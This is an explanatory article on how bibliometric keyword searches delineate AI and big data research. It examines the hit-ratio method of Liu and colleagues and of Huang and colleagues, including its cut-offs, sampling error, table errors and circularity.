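# How search terms decide which papers count as artificial intelligence or big data research

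## What is field delineation, and why is it done with search terms?

Field delineation is the task of deciding which publications belong to a research field. It is an early step in much of bibliometrics, the statistical study of scholarly publishing. To find out how many papers on artificial intelligence (AI) came out of China last year, or which universities do the most research on big data (datasets too large or too varied for ordinary software), an analyst first needs a set of papers to analyse, called a corpus. Analysts usually build one with a keyword search, in which they list terms and take every entry in a bibliographic database that contains at least one of them.

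The list of terms then defines the field for that study. The choice of terms hardly matters when a specialty has its own journals and a vocabulary that nobody else uses, because almost any sensible search will find the same papers. Zitt, Lelu and colleagues (2019), in *Bibliometric delineation of scientific fields*, compare such specialties to continents surrounded by sea and regard them as the exception. AI and big data overlap extensively with statistics, engineering, medicine and the social sciences, so different search terms can find different papers.

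### What the databases hold

A bibliographic record is a database's entry for one publication. It gives the title, the authors and their addresses, the journal, the year, the works cited and usually the abstract. The addresses let an analyst assign a paper to a country. In Web of Science, a large citation database owned by Clarivate, a record can also include funding details and two kinds of keywords, according to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Advanced Search Field Tags*. The body of the paper is not searchable, so a search cannot find a paper through a method mentioned only there.

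Authors supply some of a paper's keywords, and a computer program generates others, called Keywords Plus. Garfield and Sher (1993) explained in *KeyWords Plus* that the program counts the words and phrases in the titles of the works a paper cites, then adds the top-ranking ones to the paper's record. In their tests, where title words found 100 relevant papers, Keywords Plus found 102, including 58 that title words had missed. But a search can also return a paper because of a phrase that is common in the titles it cites, even if its authors never wrote that phrase.

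Databases differ in what they include. Clarivate's editors select the journals for Web of Science, whose main collection has more than 22,000 journals and 101 million records, according to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection*. Scopus, the rival database from the publisher Elsevier, also has more than 100 million records, plus some two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), according to *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*. OpenAlex, an open index that pools data from other collections, is much larger. It had 477 million works in January, after adding 192 million in one quarter from repositories and from DataCite, a registry of datasets and other research outputs (OpenAlex, 2026).

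arXiv is a repository to which researchers upload their own papers, mainly in computer science, mathematics and physics. The authors choose subject tags and volunteer editors check them, as Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, describe. Artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics are among the 40 tags for computer science. So for each paper on arXiv, people who know the subject have recorded a judgement on whether it is AI.

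### Why the data do not show where AI ends

Web of Science has no controlled vocabulary, meaning a fixed list of subject terms that indexers assign to each paper. *How do I search in Web of Science?*, a library guide from Karolinska Institutet, states that only free-text searching is possible. Web of Science does have a subject category for artificial intelligence, but it assigns categories to whole journals, so a paper on neural networks in a radiology journal is categorized as radiology.

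Better labels would help only so far, because people disagree about what to label. Zitt and colleagues write that there is "no ground truth basis for defining scientific domains". They describe a delineation as a decision rule that sponsors, scientists and bibliometricians work out together. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, trace the term "artificial intelligence" to the proposal that John McCarthy and colleagues wrote for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and find no universally accepted definition since. AI has absorbed so much from statistics, linguistics and neuroscience that the boundary between it and older techniques is unclear. Logistic regression, a statistical method that machine-learning courses also teach, appeared in almost 178,000 of the articles they searched, all published between 2010 and early 2020. Nothing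 in the articles' database records settles whether they are AI papers.

"AI research" is also hard to delimit because the term has three senses. It can mean work that contributes to AI as a discipline, as when computer scientists propose a faster way to train neural networks. It can mean work that uses AI as a method, as when radiologists use a neural network to find tumours in mammograms. It can also mean work that takes AI as its object of study, as when sociologists interview those radiologists about what the software has done to their jobs.

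A definition of AI research may include papers that develop AI, papers that apply it, papers that study its social effects, or any combination of the three. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, set out to find the first two, which covers both computer scientists and radiologists. Zitt and colleagues leave open whether a study of a contested, strategic technology should also include the social sciences. A ministry planning its computer science budget needs a different corpus from a research council looking for experts on AI and employment. Keyword searches apply these definitions imprecisely, because abstracts of all three kinds may well contain the phrase "neural network", and a search for that phrase cannot tell them apart.

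### How a query works on a record

A Boolean query joins terms with OR, AND and NOT, and each record in the database either satisfies it or does not. Field delineation relies mostly on OR, so matching one term is enough. Liu and colleagues started from a core query of ten central terms, beginning "Artificial Intelligen*" or "Neural Net*" or "Machine* Learning", and later expanded it into a longer list. They ran the core query as a topic search, which in Web of Science covers the title, abstract, author keywords and Keywords Plus. McNae notes in *Which fields are included in a topic search in Web of Science?* that the abstracts go back only to 1991. Earlier papers therefore have far fewer words to match, and a graph of AI papers by year can jump in 1991 simply because abstracts became searchable.

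Punctuation affects which papers a search term retrieves. According to Web of Science's *Searching the Topic Field*, neighbouring words without quotation marks are treated as if AND stood between them. A search for machine learning without quotation marks therefore retrieves any record containing both words, including one about apprentices learning to run a milling machine. Quotation marks limit the search to the phrase, but they also switch off the automatic matching of plurals and spelling variants, so the analyst has to use wildcards to include those. Web of Science's *Wildcards* lists an asterisk for any number of characters, including none, a question mark for exactly one, and a dollar sign for one or none. "Neural Net*" finds both "neural net" and "neural networks", and "Generali?ation Error*", from the longer list that Liu and colleagues built, finds both the British and the American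 spelling.

If the mammogram paper is titled "Detecting breast tumours with neural networks", it matches the second of the query's ten terms and joins the corpus. One passing mention of that term in the last line of the abstract would also be enough. If the radiologists had used a support vector machine, another machine-learning technique, and named nothing else, none of the ten terms would have matched their own words, and the paper could have entered the corpus only through Keywords Plus.

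The same phrase can also give very different totals in a single database, depending on which fields the search covers. In an example from OpenAlex's *Search*, "antimicrobial resistance" finds 118,920 works when the search covers titles and abstracts, and 241,167 when it also covers the keywords that OpenAlex assigns. A published list of search terms is of little use without the name of the database, the fields searched and the date of the search.

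In a list of this kind, "semantic search terms" are words that an analyst chose for their meaning, but the software matches them by spelling. The name "semantic search" often refers to a different method, search by vector similarity. OpenAlex's *Semantic Search* describes a version in which a language model turns each work's title and abstract into a list of 1,024 numbers and does the same to the query. The software then returns the works whose numbers are closest to the query's. A query about predicting drug toxicity can therefore find a paper that uses only the term "computational toxicology". But the result is a ranking of at most 50 works per query, and someone still has to pick a cut-off to decide which of them count. Counting papers requires a yes or no for every record, which a Boolean query gives.

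### Precision, recall and the cost of another term

Two numbers describe how well a search has done, and a third combines them. *On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020) gives the standard formulas, which in words are:

- Precision = relevant papers retrieved ÷ all papers retrieved
- Recall = relevant papers retrieved ÷ all relevant papers
- F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

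Suppose a database contains 1,000 relevant papers, and a query returns 800 papers, of which 600 are relevant. Precision is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, and recall is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. If the database holds a million records, a query that returns all of them has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.1% and its F1 score is about 0.2%.

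Now the analyst adds a broader term, say "pattern recognition", which brings in 400 new papers, 150 of them relevant. The query now returns 1,200 papers, 750 of them relevant, so recall has risen to 75% and precision has dropped to 62.5%. Adding a term with OR can never lower recall, because OR removes nothing. Precision falls whenever the new papers are relevant at a lower rate than the papers already in the corpus. They usually are, because analysts start with the most distinctive terms and add broader ones later. The F1 score has barely moved, from 67% to 68%, although the corpus has grown by half, so two searches with nearly the same score can give quite different pictures of a field.

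How much precision a search loses as its recall rises depends on the subject's vocabulary. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) describes analysts who aimed for recall of at least 60 to 70%. They could sometimes raise recall without losing precision when a subject had clear terms of its own, but found this much harder when its core ideas combined several dimensions. Zitt and colleagues give the example of nanotechnology, where the prefix "nano" retrieves many irrelevant papers. Narrow terms such as "quantum dots" are far more precise, but even many of them together may not cover the whole field. Some analysts accept that risk and use the narrower list. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016) leaves out "climate variability" because biologists and doctors also use the phrase, on the assumption that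 other terms will retrieve the relevant papers.

Recall is also difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of the relevant AI papers. In practice, analysts measure it on a benchmark set, a smaller group of papers that they treat as belonging to the field.

### Why keywords, and who uses the results

Despite these difficulties, keyword search became the usual tool for practical reasons. It does not need training data, as a classifier (a model that learns from labelled papers) does, or a citation network, as research clusters (groups of papers linked by citations) do. Schoeberl and colleagues say it appeals largely because it is easy to get started with. It is also easy to inspect. Zitt and colleagues note that people easily understand a query made of words. An expert who disagrees with a term can point to it, and another analyst can rerun the query. *Interdisciplinary collaboration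 in research networks* (2018), a study of energy research in Greece, expanded its keyword list by a fixed procedure to make the work reproducible.

Each of these advantages is weaker than it first appears. Plain words can be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues found more than 10,500 publications in which "AI" occurred together with "artificial insemination", and left the abbreviation out of their query. A list of terms is easy to start, but Schoeberl and colleagues warn that developing, testing and maintaining a good one takes a great deal of time, since the words that mark AI research change from one decade to the next. A query can also be repeated, but running it on OpenAlex before and after the database added 192 million works means searching two very different collections.

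The people who rely on the counts seldom see how the papers were selected. Liu and colleagues wrote for researchers, funders, companies and policymakers. Schoeberl and colleagues work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre whose analysts have used such collections of papers to compare countries' AI output.

Field delineation can also matter within a single institution. Sjögårde (2022) followed a project at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, whose managers wanted to know which of the institute's researchers were working with AI. A keyword query returned 78,519 publications from 2016 to 2021, and 353 of them had an author at the institute. The project leader used the results to find interviewees he had not known about. He had picked the search terms himself from a list of candidates, and the search would have missed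 any colleague whose papers matched none of the terms he chose.

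## How is a keyword definition of AI research built?

The project leader at Karolinska Institutet chose his search terms by judgement, and a colleague given the same candidates might have chosen others. Liu and colleagues tried to replace most of that judgement with a procedure. They wanted to find AI papers even when the record does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". They gathered papers that they took to be about AI, collected the papers' keywords, and tested each keyword against a short core query. The finished query has 99 search terms, counting spelling variants together, plus one Web of Science subject category. They published the counts behind their decisions, so readers can check each term.

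### Gathering papers to learn from

On 21 February 2020, Liu and colleagues searched two parts of Web of Science, the Science Citation Index Expanded and the Social Sciences Citation Index, for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The search covered all years and returned 24,807 records. Many described uses of AI in particular industries, which Liu and colleagues did not want because they meant to learn the vocabulary of AI itself from the papers they kept.

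The researchers first limited the set to eight subject categories, seven branches of computer science plus robotics, which left 9,422 records. They then read the titles and abstracts and deleted 818 records that dealt with applications, leaving 8,604. The category filter removed 15,385 records that nobody had read, almost nineteen times as many as the reading did. It would have removed a paper in a medical journal even if the paper proposed a new kind of neural network.

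Liu and colleagues' second source was a list of 19 specialised journals. They chose these from the public SCImago Journal Rankings and from the journals recommended by the China Computer Federation, a professional society. Eleven of the 19 are on both lists, and eight are only on SCImago's. They left out journals about applications, such as *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The 19 journals supplied 32,640 records, nearly four times as many as the phrase search, so the choice of journals strongly influenced the resulting vocabulary. Four of the journal titles contain the word "learning", while none contains "vision", "speech" or "language".

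The two sets together formed the benchmark. Removing applications at this stage affected which search terms Liu and colleagues identified, but the final corpus still includes applications because the finished query searches every field in the two indexes and no later step removes them. For example, the query returns a radiologist's paper on finding tumours with neural networks, even though the search terms came from people who develop AI.

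### From keywords to a core query

Liu and colleagues next extracted the author keywords and Keywords Plus from the benchmark set. They dropped keywords that appeared fewer than three times, along with general words such as "system" and "design", and looked up the meaning of the rest online. This left 214 candidate terms, 111 from the phrase search and 103 more from the journals.

Ten of the 214 candidate keywords became the core query. They are "artificial intelligence" itself and the nine keywords that most often appear with it: neural networks, machine learning, expert systems, natural language processing, deep learning, reinforcement learning, learning algorithms, supervised or unsupervised learning, and intelligent agents. Six of the ten refer to learning or to neural networks. Every other candidate was then tested against this list.

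Some of the remaining 204 candidates, like "deep belief network", are hardly used outside AI, while others, like "logistic regression" and "Markov chain", are common statistical tools that AI researchers also use. Adding all 204 would have raised recall but greatly reduced precision, so Liu and colleagues needed a way to sort them.

### The hit ratio

They used a measure called the hit ratio, which Huang, Schuehle and colleagues had devised for big data in *A systematic method to create search strategies for emerging technologies* (2015). Let A be the set of papers that the core query finds and B the set that a candidate term finds. Then:

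Hit ratio = |A ∩ B| ÷ |B|

The vertical bars mean "the number of papers in", and A ∩ B is the set of papers that both searches find. If a candidate finds 1,000 papers and the core query also finds 600 of them, the hit ratio is 60%. Liu and colleagues calculated it on English-language journal articles published between 2010 and March 2020, and applied three rules:

- At 70% or above, they accepted the term without reading any papers.
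- At 30% or below, they rejected it, also without reading any.
- In between, they read 25 abstracts chosen at random from the papers that the candidate found and the core query did not. They accepted the term if more than half of the 25 were related to AI.

Of the 204 candidate terms, 28 were accepted and 92 rejected without reading any papers. The other 84 were checked by reading papers, and 61 of them were accepted. It makes sense to read only the papers outside A, because a new term can add only those to the corpus.

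Three terms show how the rules work.

| Search term | Papers found | Also found by core query | Hit ratio | Not found by core query | Relevant abstracts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple kernel learning" | 694 | 259 | 37.3% | 435 | 25 of 25 | Accepted |
| "Adaptive learning" | 1,514 | 602 | 39.8% | 912 | 12 of 25 | Rejected |
| "Computer vision" | 11,386 | 3,268 | 28.7% | 8,118 | None read | Rejected |

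Multiple kernel learning is a machine-learning technique that combines several measures of how similar two data points are. More than 60% of the papers that mention it use none of the core terms, but all 25 sampled abstracts were about AI, so the term was included. "Adaptive learning" had a slightly higher hit ratio but was excluded because only 12 of its 25 abstracts were relevant. This may be because the phrase is also common in education, where it means teaching that adjusts to each student.

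Liu and colleagues rejected the search term "computer vision", the study of how computers extract information from images, because its hit ratio was 1.3 percentage points below the cut-off. The hit ratio is the share of a term's papers that the core query also finds. If the core query had found another 148 computer vision papers, Liu and colleagues would have read some of the term's papers before deciding. Instead, they rejected the term without looking at any of the 8,118 papers that the core query had missed.

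### Are the cut-offs in the right place?

Liu and colleagues write that no agreed standard exists for the cut-offs, and that they based theirs on judgement and trial and error. Their cut-offs are the same as those Huang and colleagues had used for big data.

Some terms came very close to the cut-offs. "Transfer learning" has a hit ratio of 1,588 out of 2,269, which is just below 70%, though the published table rounds it to 70.0%. With one more shared paper, the term would have been included without a reading. Instead it went to a reading and passed with 21 out of 25. "Cognitive robotics", at 54 out of 183, was excluded because it was one shared paper short of a reading. If the lower cut-off had been 28%, six more terms would have gone to a reading: cognitive robotics, knowledge-based systems, affective computing, computer vision, text mining and natural language generation.

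The 30% cut-off probably excluded some good terms, because good terms were still common just above it. Liu and colleagues read abstracts for ten terms with hit ratios between 30.5% and 33.4%, and five of the ten passed. "Label propagation", "hypergraph learning" and "intelligent algorithm" each scored 25 out of 25, and "one-class classifiers" scored 24. Reading 25 abstracts for each of the 92 rejected terms would have added about 2,300 abstracts to the roughly 2,100 already read for the terms in the middle, about doubling the work.

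The upper cut-off has a similar weakness. A high hit ratio means that the core query already finds most of a term's papers, but the term adds only the remaining papers, and many of those can be irrelevant. "Heuristic dynamic programming" had a hit ratio of 68.7%, and only 5 of the 25 abstracts outside the core query were relevant. "Recurrent network" had a hit ratio of 58.4%, and only 4 were relevant. Either term would have been added without anyone reading these abstracts if its hit ratio had been above 70%.

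Accepting these terms unread had a limited effect, because terms that overlap so heavily with the core query cannot add many articles. Subtracting the published counts shows that the 28 terms accepted this way could add at most 6,730 articles, and fewer after duplicates are removed. About a third of those, 2,217, come from "learning model", another phrase used in education research. "Support vector machine", which was accepted after a reading, could add 19,028 on its own. The corpus therefore grew beyond the core query mostly through terms that Liu and colleagues had judged from 25 abstracts each.

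### How much can 25 abstracts show?

When 12 of 25 abstracts are relevant, the share in the sample is 48%. The share among all 912 papers that "adaptive learning" would have added could be quite different, simply because of which 25 came up. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to say how different. It contains every true share that lies close enough to the sample's share for chance to explain the gap, where "close enough" means within 1.96 standard errors. With p for the share in the sample, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

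(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.48 and n = 25, this gives 0.483 ± 0.182, or about 30% to 67%. The sample is therefore equally consistent with a term whose extra papers are mostly irrelevant and one that adds two relevant papers for every irrelevant one. The lowest score of any accepted term was 14 out of 25, which gives an interval of 37% to 73%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so a rule that accepts one term and rejects the other is close to choosing at random.

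The rule can also misjudge a term by chance. Suppose 60% of the papers a term would add really are about AI. The term should pass, but in about 15% of samples, 12 or fewer of the 25 abstracts will be relevant and it will fail. A term with a true share of 40% has the same chance of passing when it should fail. The uncertainty shrinks slowly as the sample grows. If Liu and colleagues had read 100 abstracts and found 48 relevant, the interval would still have run from 38% to 58%.

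Sampling error matters little for "multiple kernel learning", which scored 25 out of 25. Its interval runs from 87% to 100%, so the term clearly passes. Many of the accepted terms scored 23 or more. Sampling error matters more for terms near the cutoff, some of which find many articles. "Adaptive learning", "bio-inspired computing", "feature selection" and "feature extraction" each failed with 12 out of 25. "Feature extraction" finds 12,125 articles that the core query does not. If the reader had judged one more of its abstracts relevant, the term would have passed and could have added up to that many articles, equal to 3.6% of the 337,174 that the finished query returned for almost the same years.

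A reader could easily have judged one abstract differently, because Liu and colleagues counted abstracts "related to artificial intelligence" without giving a written test for what that meant. Feature extraction turns raw data, such as a sound recording, into the measurements that a program will use to sort it. Whether an engineer who does this to vibration data from a gearbox is doing AI research depends on the definition that the search was supposed to supply.

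A small sample can be enough to justify including a term but still leave the size of the field uncertain. For "support vector machine", 20 of the 25 sampled articles were relevant, so the term clearly belongs in the query, but the interval for its precision is 61% to 91%. The term could add 19,028 articles, of which between about 11,600 and 17,300 are relevant.

### Errors in the published tables

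The published tables contain a few errors. The table of decisions marks "statistical relational learning" as "Exclude", although the term scored 25 out of 25. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the term appears in the final query and the stated total of 61 accepted terms is correct only if it is counted. Someone who rebuilt the query from the table of decisions instead of copying the final version would omit the term and miss at most 39 articles.

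The reported figures contain three errors, none of which changes the final query. For "stochastic gradient descent", the table lists 321 papers found and 585 shared with the core query. These numbers are swapped, since the overlap can't exceed the total, and the hit ratio of 54.9% matches the correct order. "PAC learning", a mathematical theory of when a program can learn from examples, has 64 papers, of which the core query finds 40. That leaves 24 to sample, but the table reports 25 relevant abstracts out of 25. The hit ratio for the abbreviation "AI" is 17.4% in the table but 17.8% in the text, and the counts in the table, 3,119 out of 17,949, give 17.4%.

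### Why the test is circular

The hit ratio has a more serious problem, which even perfect tables and very large samples would not fix. It measures the share of a term's papers that also use the core words. A low value has two possible causes, which call for opposite decisions about the term, but Liu and colleagues treated it as a sign that the term had little to do with AI.

Two terms can have the same hit ratio even when only one should be rejected. Suppose a statistical technique appears in 1,000 papers. AI researchers wrote 250 of them, all of which mention machine learning, and doctors and economists wrote the other 750. The hit ratio is 25%, and rejecting the term is right because it would add 750 irrelevant papers. Now suppose a branch of AI has 1,000 papers, all of them relevant. Its researchers have their own journals and vocabulary, and only 250 of the papers use "machine learning"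 or another core term. The hit ratio is again 25%, but rejecting this term loses up to 750 relevant papers of the kind that Liu and colleagues built the longer query to find.

Logistic regression is an example of the first kind. Its hit ratio is 2.0%, and most people would agree that its nearly 178,000 articles do not belong in an AI corpus. Speech recognition looks more like the second. The core query finds 995 of its 5,012 articles, or 19.9%. For decades, the usual tool for recognising speech was the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, and that term was also excluded, with a hit ratio of 15.1%. So a paper on recognising spoken digits with hidden Markov models might match none of the 99 search terms, although recognising speech has been a goal of AI for most of its history.

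The core query's emphasis on learning makes this worse for some branches than for others. A candidate whose papers tend to mention neural networks or machine learning gets a high ratio. AI also has an older tradition, in which programs work with explicit rules, facts and logic, and many of its terms did badly:

- "Automated planning": 52 of 248 articles shared with the core query, or 21.0%
- "Knowledge representation": 409 of 2,007, or 20.4%
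- "Commonsense reasoning": 9 of 51, or about 18%
- "Automated reasoning": 33 of 255, or 12.9%

All four terms were excluded without anyone reading a sample of their abstracts. For "commonsense reasoning", only 42 articles lay outside the core query, and someone could have read all their abstracts in an afternoon. The query still covers part of the tradition, since "expert systems" is a core term and "rule-based system" and "inductive logic programming" were accepted after their abstracts were read. But "rule-based system" had a hit ratio of 35.7% and scored 21 out of 25 in that reading, while the closely related "knowledge-based system", at 29.2%, was never checked this way.

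The choice of candidate terms, which comes before the hit ratio, is also circular. The candidates came from the keywords of the benchmark set, so a branch of AI might have supplied none if it rarely appeared in the 19 journals and its authors rarely wrote "artificial intelligence". The published tables don't show which terms were never tested.

### What the hand checks and the subject category put back

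Liu and colleagues did not choose terms only by their overlap with the core query. For 84 terms, they also looked at papers outside that query, and most of the terms that passed had nearly half or more of their papers there. Examples include "multiple kernel learning" and "label propagation", which had a hit ratio of 32.9%. The selection of these terms was not circular, because a person judged the papers by what they were about. But this check covered only terms with hit ratios above 30%, and a branch with its own vocabulary is most likely to use terms below that cutoff.

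Rejecting a term also does not remove every paper that uses it. Many computer vision papers mention a support vector machine, a random forest or a convolutional network, and all three terms are in the finished query. Others match through Keywords Plus. Rejecting "computer vision" therefore excluded at most the 8,118 computer vision articles that were outside the core query. A search for "computer vision" that left out everything the finished query returns would give the actual number, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

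Their last step added papers by journal rather than by search term. They joined the search terms with OR to the Web of Science subject category "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence", so that every article in a journal with that label entered the corpus. Clarivate's *Help Center* lists nine technologies as examples of what the category covers. Three of them, neural networks, expert systems and natural language processing, are core terms. Three others, computer vision, pattern recognition and speech recognition, are terms they had rejected using the hit ratio. Fuzzy systems, also on the list, had a mixed result: "fuzzy logic" was rejected at 22.4%, while "neuro-fuzzy" passed its reading with 25 out of 25. The finished query therefore combines two different judgements of what counts as AI, because the Web of Science category includes several subjects that the keyword procedure excluded.

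The category puts back a paper on recognising spoken digits if it appeared in a journal with the AI label, but not if it appeared in an acoustics journal without that label. Liu and colleagues applied the whole query to articles from 1991 to May 2020 and got 464,373, of which 43.8% were in the AI category. The other 56.2% were included only because they matched a search term. The category's share of the articles fell from 51.1% in the 1990s to 40.2% from 2011 onwards. As AI research spreads into other journals, the category covers less of it, and the results depend more on the choice of search terms.

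### "Computer vision" and other missing terms

Bernd Beckert and Henning Kroll of Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, reviewed the query three years later in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2024). They thought its lists probably covered the field well for the time and found them more precise than an earlier OECD list. But they noted that the lists lacked "computer vision", "natural language generation", "generative model" and "chatbot", each of which had become important by 2024.

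Beckert and Kroll attribute all four omissions to the hit ratio's threshold, but that explains only the first two. "Generative model" and "chatbot" had hit ratios of 33.4% and 43.8%, high enough for a reader to check 25 abstracts for each term, and were left out because only 10 and 8 of those abstracts were relevant. The chatbot papers in that sample were from the 2010s, so anyone updating the query might well get a different result from more recent papers. No one read abstracts for computer vision, so an update would have to assess that term for the first time.

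Reading the articles might also have led to rejecting "computer vision". The phrase also appears in work that many people would not call AI, such as measuring fruit on a conveyor belt by counting dark pixels in a photograph. "Feature extraction" and "pattern classification", which are common in the same kind of work, scored 12 and 11 out of 25. The decision is open to objection because the hit ratio could not settle whether the term belonged, and the choice affected 8,118 articles.

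More recent keyword lists often include "computer vision". Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched Scopus for 203 keywords, including that one. They analyzed which papers become highly cited or introduce new ideas, and their findings held when they repeated the analysis with three narrower lists, one of them limited to a few unambiguous terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning".

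## How is big data research found, when much of the work predates the phrase?

Huang and colleagues devised the hit ratio for big data research. They adopt a definition of big data as analytical technologies that have existed for years but now run faster, on a larger scale and for more users. These technologies include data mining, the automatic search for patterns in data, and the data warehouse, a central store that an organisation builds for analysis. They call the names of these older technologies legacy terms.

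A search for "big data" misses papers that use older terms, while a search for the older terms also returns many papers on datasets of ordinary size. Huang and colleagues ran several queries on English-language records from 2008 to 2014 in the Science Citation Index Expanded. A search for "big data" found 1,162 records. A search for 11 terms from a 2013 study by Park and Leydesdorff found 4,230, even though it covered only titles. Removing one older term, "data mining", cut that total to 2,320.

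Their own query returned 2,681 records from the same index. They had planned to build the query from four sources: words specific to big data, older words that count only under a condition, specialised journals, and works that big data papers often cite. Only the first two supplied any records.

### Words specific to big data

Huang and colleagues first searched five databases for "big data", including one of patents and one of US research grants. The terms that appeared with it most often were MapReduce, a method from Google for splitting a calculation across many computers, and Hadoop, free software that works the same way. They then showed these terms, along with Park and Leydesdorff's, to big data researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The researchers warned that "data mining", "data warehouse" and "data integration" had long been in use. They considered "cloud computing"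 and three other terms important to big data but not specific to it.

The resulting core query was "Big Data", MapReduce, Hadoop, HBase, NoSQL and NewSQL, plus two spelling variants. HBase, NoSQL and NewSQL refer to database software. In five Web of Science indexes, two of them for conference papers, the query found 4,738 records from 2008 to 2014. The phrase "big data" alone found 2,444 articles, reviews and proceedings papers, so the names of software and methods added roughly half of the core records.

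The starting year was also a choice. Huang and colleagues picked 2008 because *Nature* published a special issue on big data that September, which they describe as one possible beginning of the field. The corpus excludes any earlier paper, whatever words it uses.

### Older words, on one condition

To include older terms without taking in all of data mining, Huang and colleagues counted them only if the record also contained one of 14 expressions that mostly describe large or irregular data, such as "massive data", "large-scale data", "petabyte" or "unstructured data". A paper on predicting disk failures from "a petabyte of server logs" would be included, because "predict*" is one of the older terms and "petabyte" is one of the 14 expressions. If the phrase had been "logs from 50,000 servers" and the record had contained no other listed expression, the query would have missed the paper.

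The hit ratio for big data therefore has one more set in it than the version that Liu and colleagues later used for AI. Let A be the papers that the core query finds, B the papers with one of the 14 size expressions, and C the papers with the candidate term. Then:

Hit ratio = |A ∩ B ∩ C| ÷ |B ∩ C|

Huang and colleagues took candidate search terms from the most common keywords of the 2,444 papers with the phrase "big data". Removing core terms and very general words left 58. Seven needed no test because other terms covered them, as "analytic*" covers "data analytics". Of the 51 they tested, ten had hit ratios above 70%, and they read at least 20 records for each of the other 41. The table shows seven of the tested terms.

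| Candidate term | Papers that also have a size expression | Of these, found by core query | Hit ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cloud comput*" | 406 | 326 | 80.3% | Accepted unread |
| "Machine learning" | 194 | 128 | 66.0% | Accepted after reading |
| "Model*" | 1,579 | 817 | 51.7% | Rejected after reading |
| "Data min*" | 528 | 272 | 51.5% | Accepted after reading |
| "Design*" | 1,047 | 538 | 51.4% | Rejected after reading |
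| "GIS" (geographic information systems) | 79 | 27 | 34.2% | Accepted after reading |
| "Text min*" | 78 | 25 | 32.1% | Rejected after reading |

The hit ratio did little to separate relevant search terms from general ones here. "Data mining" scored almost exactly the same as "model" and "design", two words that appear in every branch of engineering, and only the reading distinguished them. This happened because one of the size expressions, "big" within a word of "data", matches the phrase "big data" itself. Every paper with that phrase is therefore in both A and B, so even a word with no special connection to big data will get a hit ratio of about half.

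That also explains why no big data candidate fell to 30% or below. The same cut-off removed nearly half of the AI query's candidates, because Liu and colleagues applied it to a ratio without the size condition.

Huang and colleagues accepted 31 of the candidate terms. Oddly, these included "security", which they had marked as a term of low relevance, meaning that more than half of the sampled papers were off the subject. The complete query found 6,928 records, about 2,200 more than the core query. From random samples of ten records per year, they estimated that nearly 90% of the corpus was closely related to big data. They give no separate figure for the records that the older words added. If every core record was relevant, only about 68% of the added ones would have to be relevant for the whole corpus to reach 90%.

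### When two search terms find the same papers

The hit ratio compares each candidate only with the core query, not with the other candidates, so the finished list contains both "Distributed" and "Distributed Comput*", although every record that matches the second also matches the first. Huang and colleagues did catch one redundant term, HDFS (Hadoop's file system), which they dropped because the core query already found all 51 papers that matched it.

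Miyazaki and Ruiz-Navas (2021), in *Identifying Applications Emerging from the Knowledge Convergence of Big Data and Broadcasting*, used a query that they had built three years earlier by enlarging the 2015 query. While building it, they proposed the Significance of Interception Ratio, which measures how far search terms depend on one another in the documents they retrieve. Applying this measure to the 2015 query led them to adjust five terms, a contribution they called slight. A simpler step, systematically collecting search terms from earlier studies, helped much more. It added 37 terms, removed three and raised recall by about 24%.

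Missing terms understandably mattered more than redundant ones, which leave the corpus unchanged. Leaving out a term can exclude papers that no other term will find.

The enlarged query returned 44,801 articles for 2008 to 2016, more than six times as many records as Huang and colleagues found for 2008 to 2014. Two extra years of fast growth and a 24% gain in recall seem unlikely to account for the whole difference, which Miyazaki and Ruiz-Navas do not explain.

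### Journals and cited works

The third source was specialised journals. Huang and colleagues say they found nine on big data but list eight, the oldest founded in 2013. Web of Science did not yet index them, so they added no records. Journals of "data science" were available, but too many of their papers were about other things. A new field's own journals therefore help little in the years when people most want to measure it. The delay in indexing can be short, though. *Discovering interactions of big data research*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, reused the query for 2000 to 2015, and by then the journal *Big Data* supplied 62 of the papers it retrieved.

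The fourth source was the works that big data papers cite. A work that many papers in the corpus cite may belong to the field even if no search term matches it. Huang and colleagues found 171 works cited more than 20 times in their corpus. About a third were in Web of Science, and 35 of those were in the indexes and years that the query covered. The query had missed 18 of the 35.

The 18 missed papers are among the clearest examples of influential data-intensive work without the "big data" label. One of them, "Computational Social Science", has 45 citations in the corpus. Others are about detecting influenza epidemics from search-engine queries (34 citations) and how individuals move around (26). "Top 10 Algorithms in Data Mining" has a legacy term in its title, but the query missed it, so it must have lacked a size expression.

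Huang and colleagues left all 18 out. They wrote that the missing papers tended to be in the biosciences and genomics, which they considered somewhat outside their subject. Going by the titles, that describes eight of the 18. The reason does not apply to the other ten, which are mostly about computing, with the rest on social science and human movement. Adding 18 papers to a corpus of 6,928 would hardly have changed the totals. But the query missed half of the eligible works that the papers in its own corpus cite most, so it is a poor guide to where the field's ideas came from.

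### Before and after the phrase

The older work is easy to find for someone who knows the people or the meetings. Kitsuregawa, in *Big Data*, recalls a large Japanese research programme he joined before the term "big data" was in use. His group wanted a database engine that could handle a thousand times more data at the same speed. In the United States, the National Research Council's *Massive Data Sets* (1996) collected the papers of a workshop on the subject. One is titled "Information Retrieval and the Statistics of Large Data Sets". The 14 size expressions include "massive data" and "large-scale data" but not "large data".

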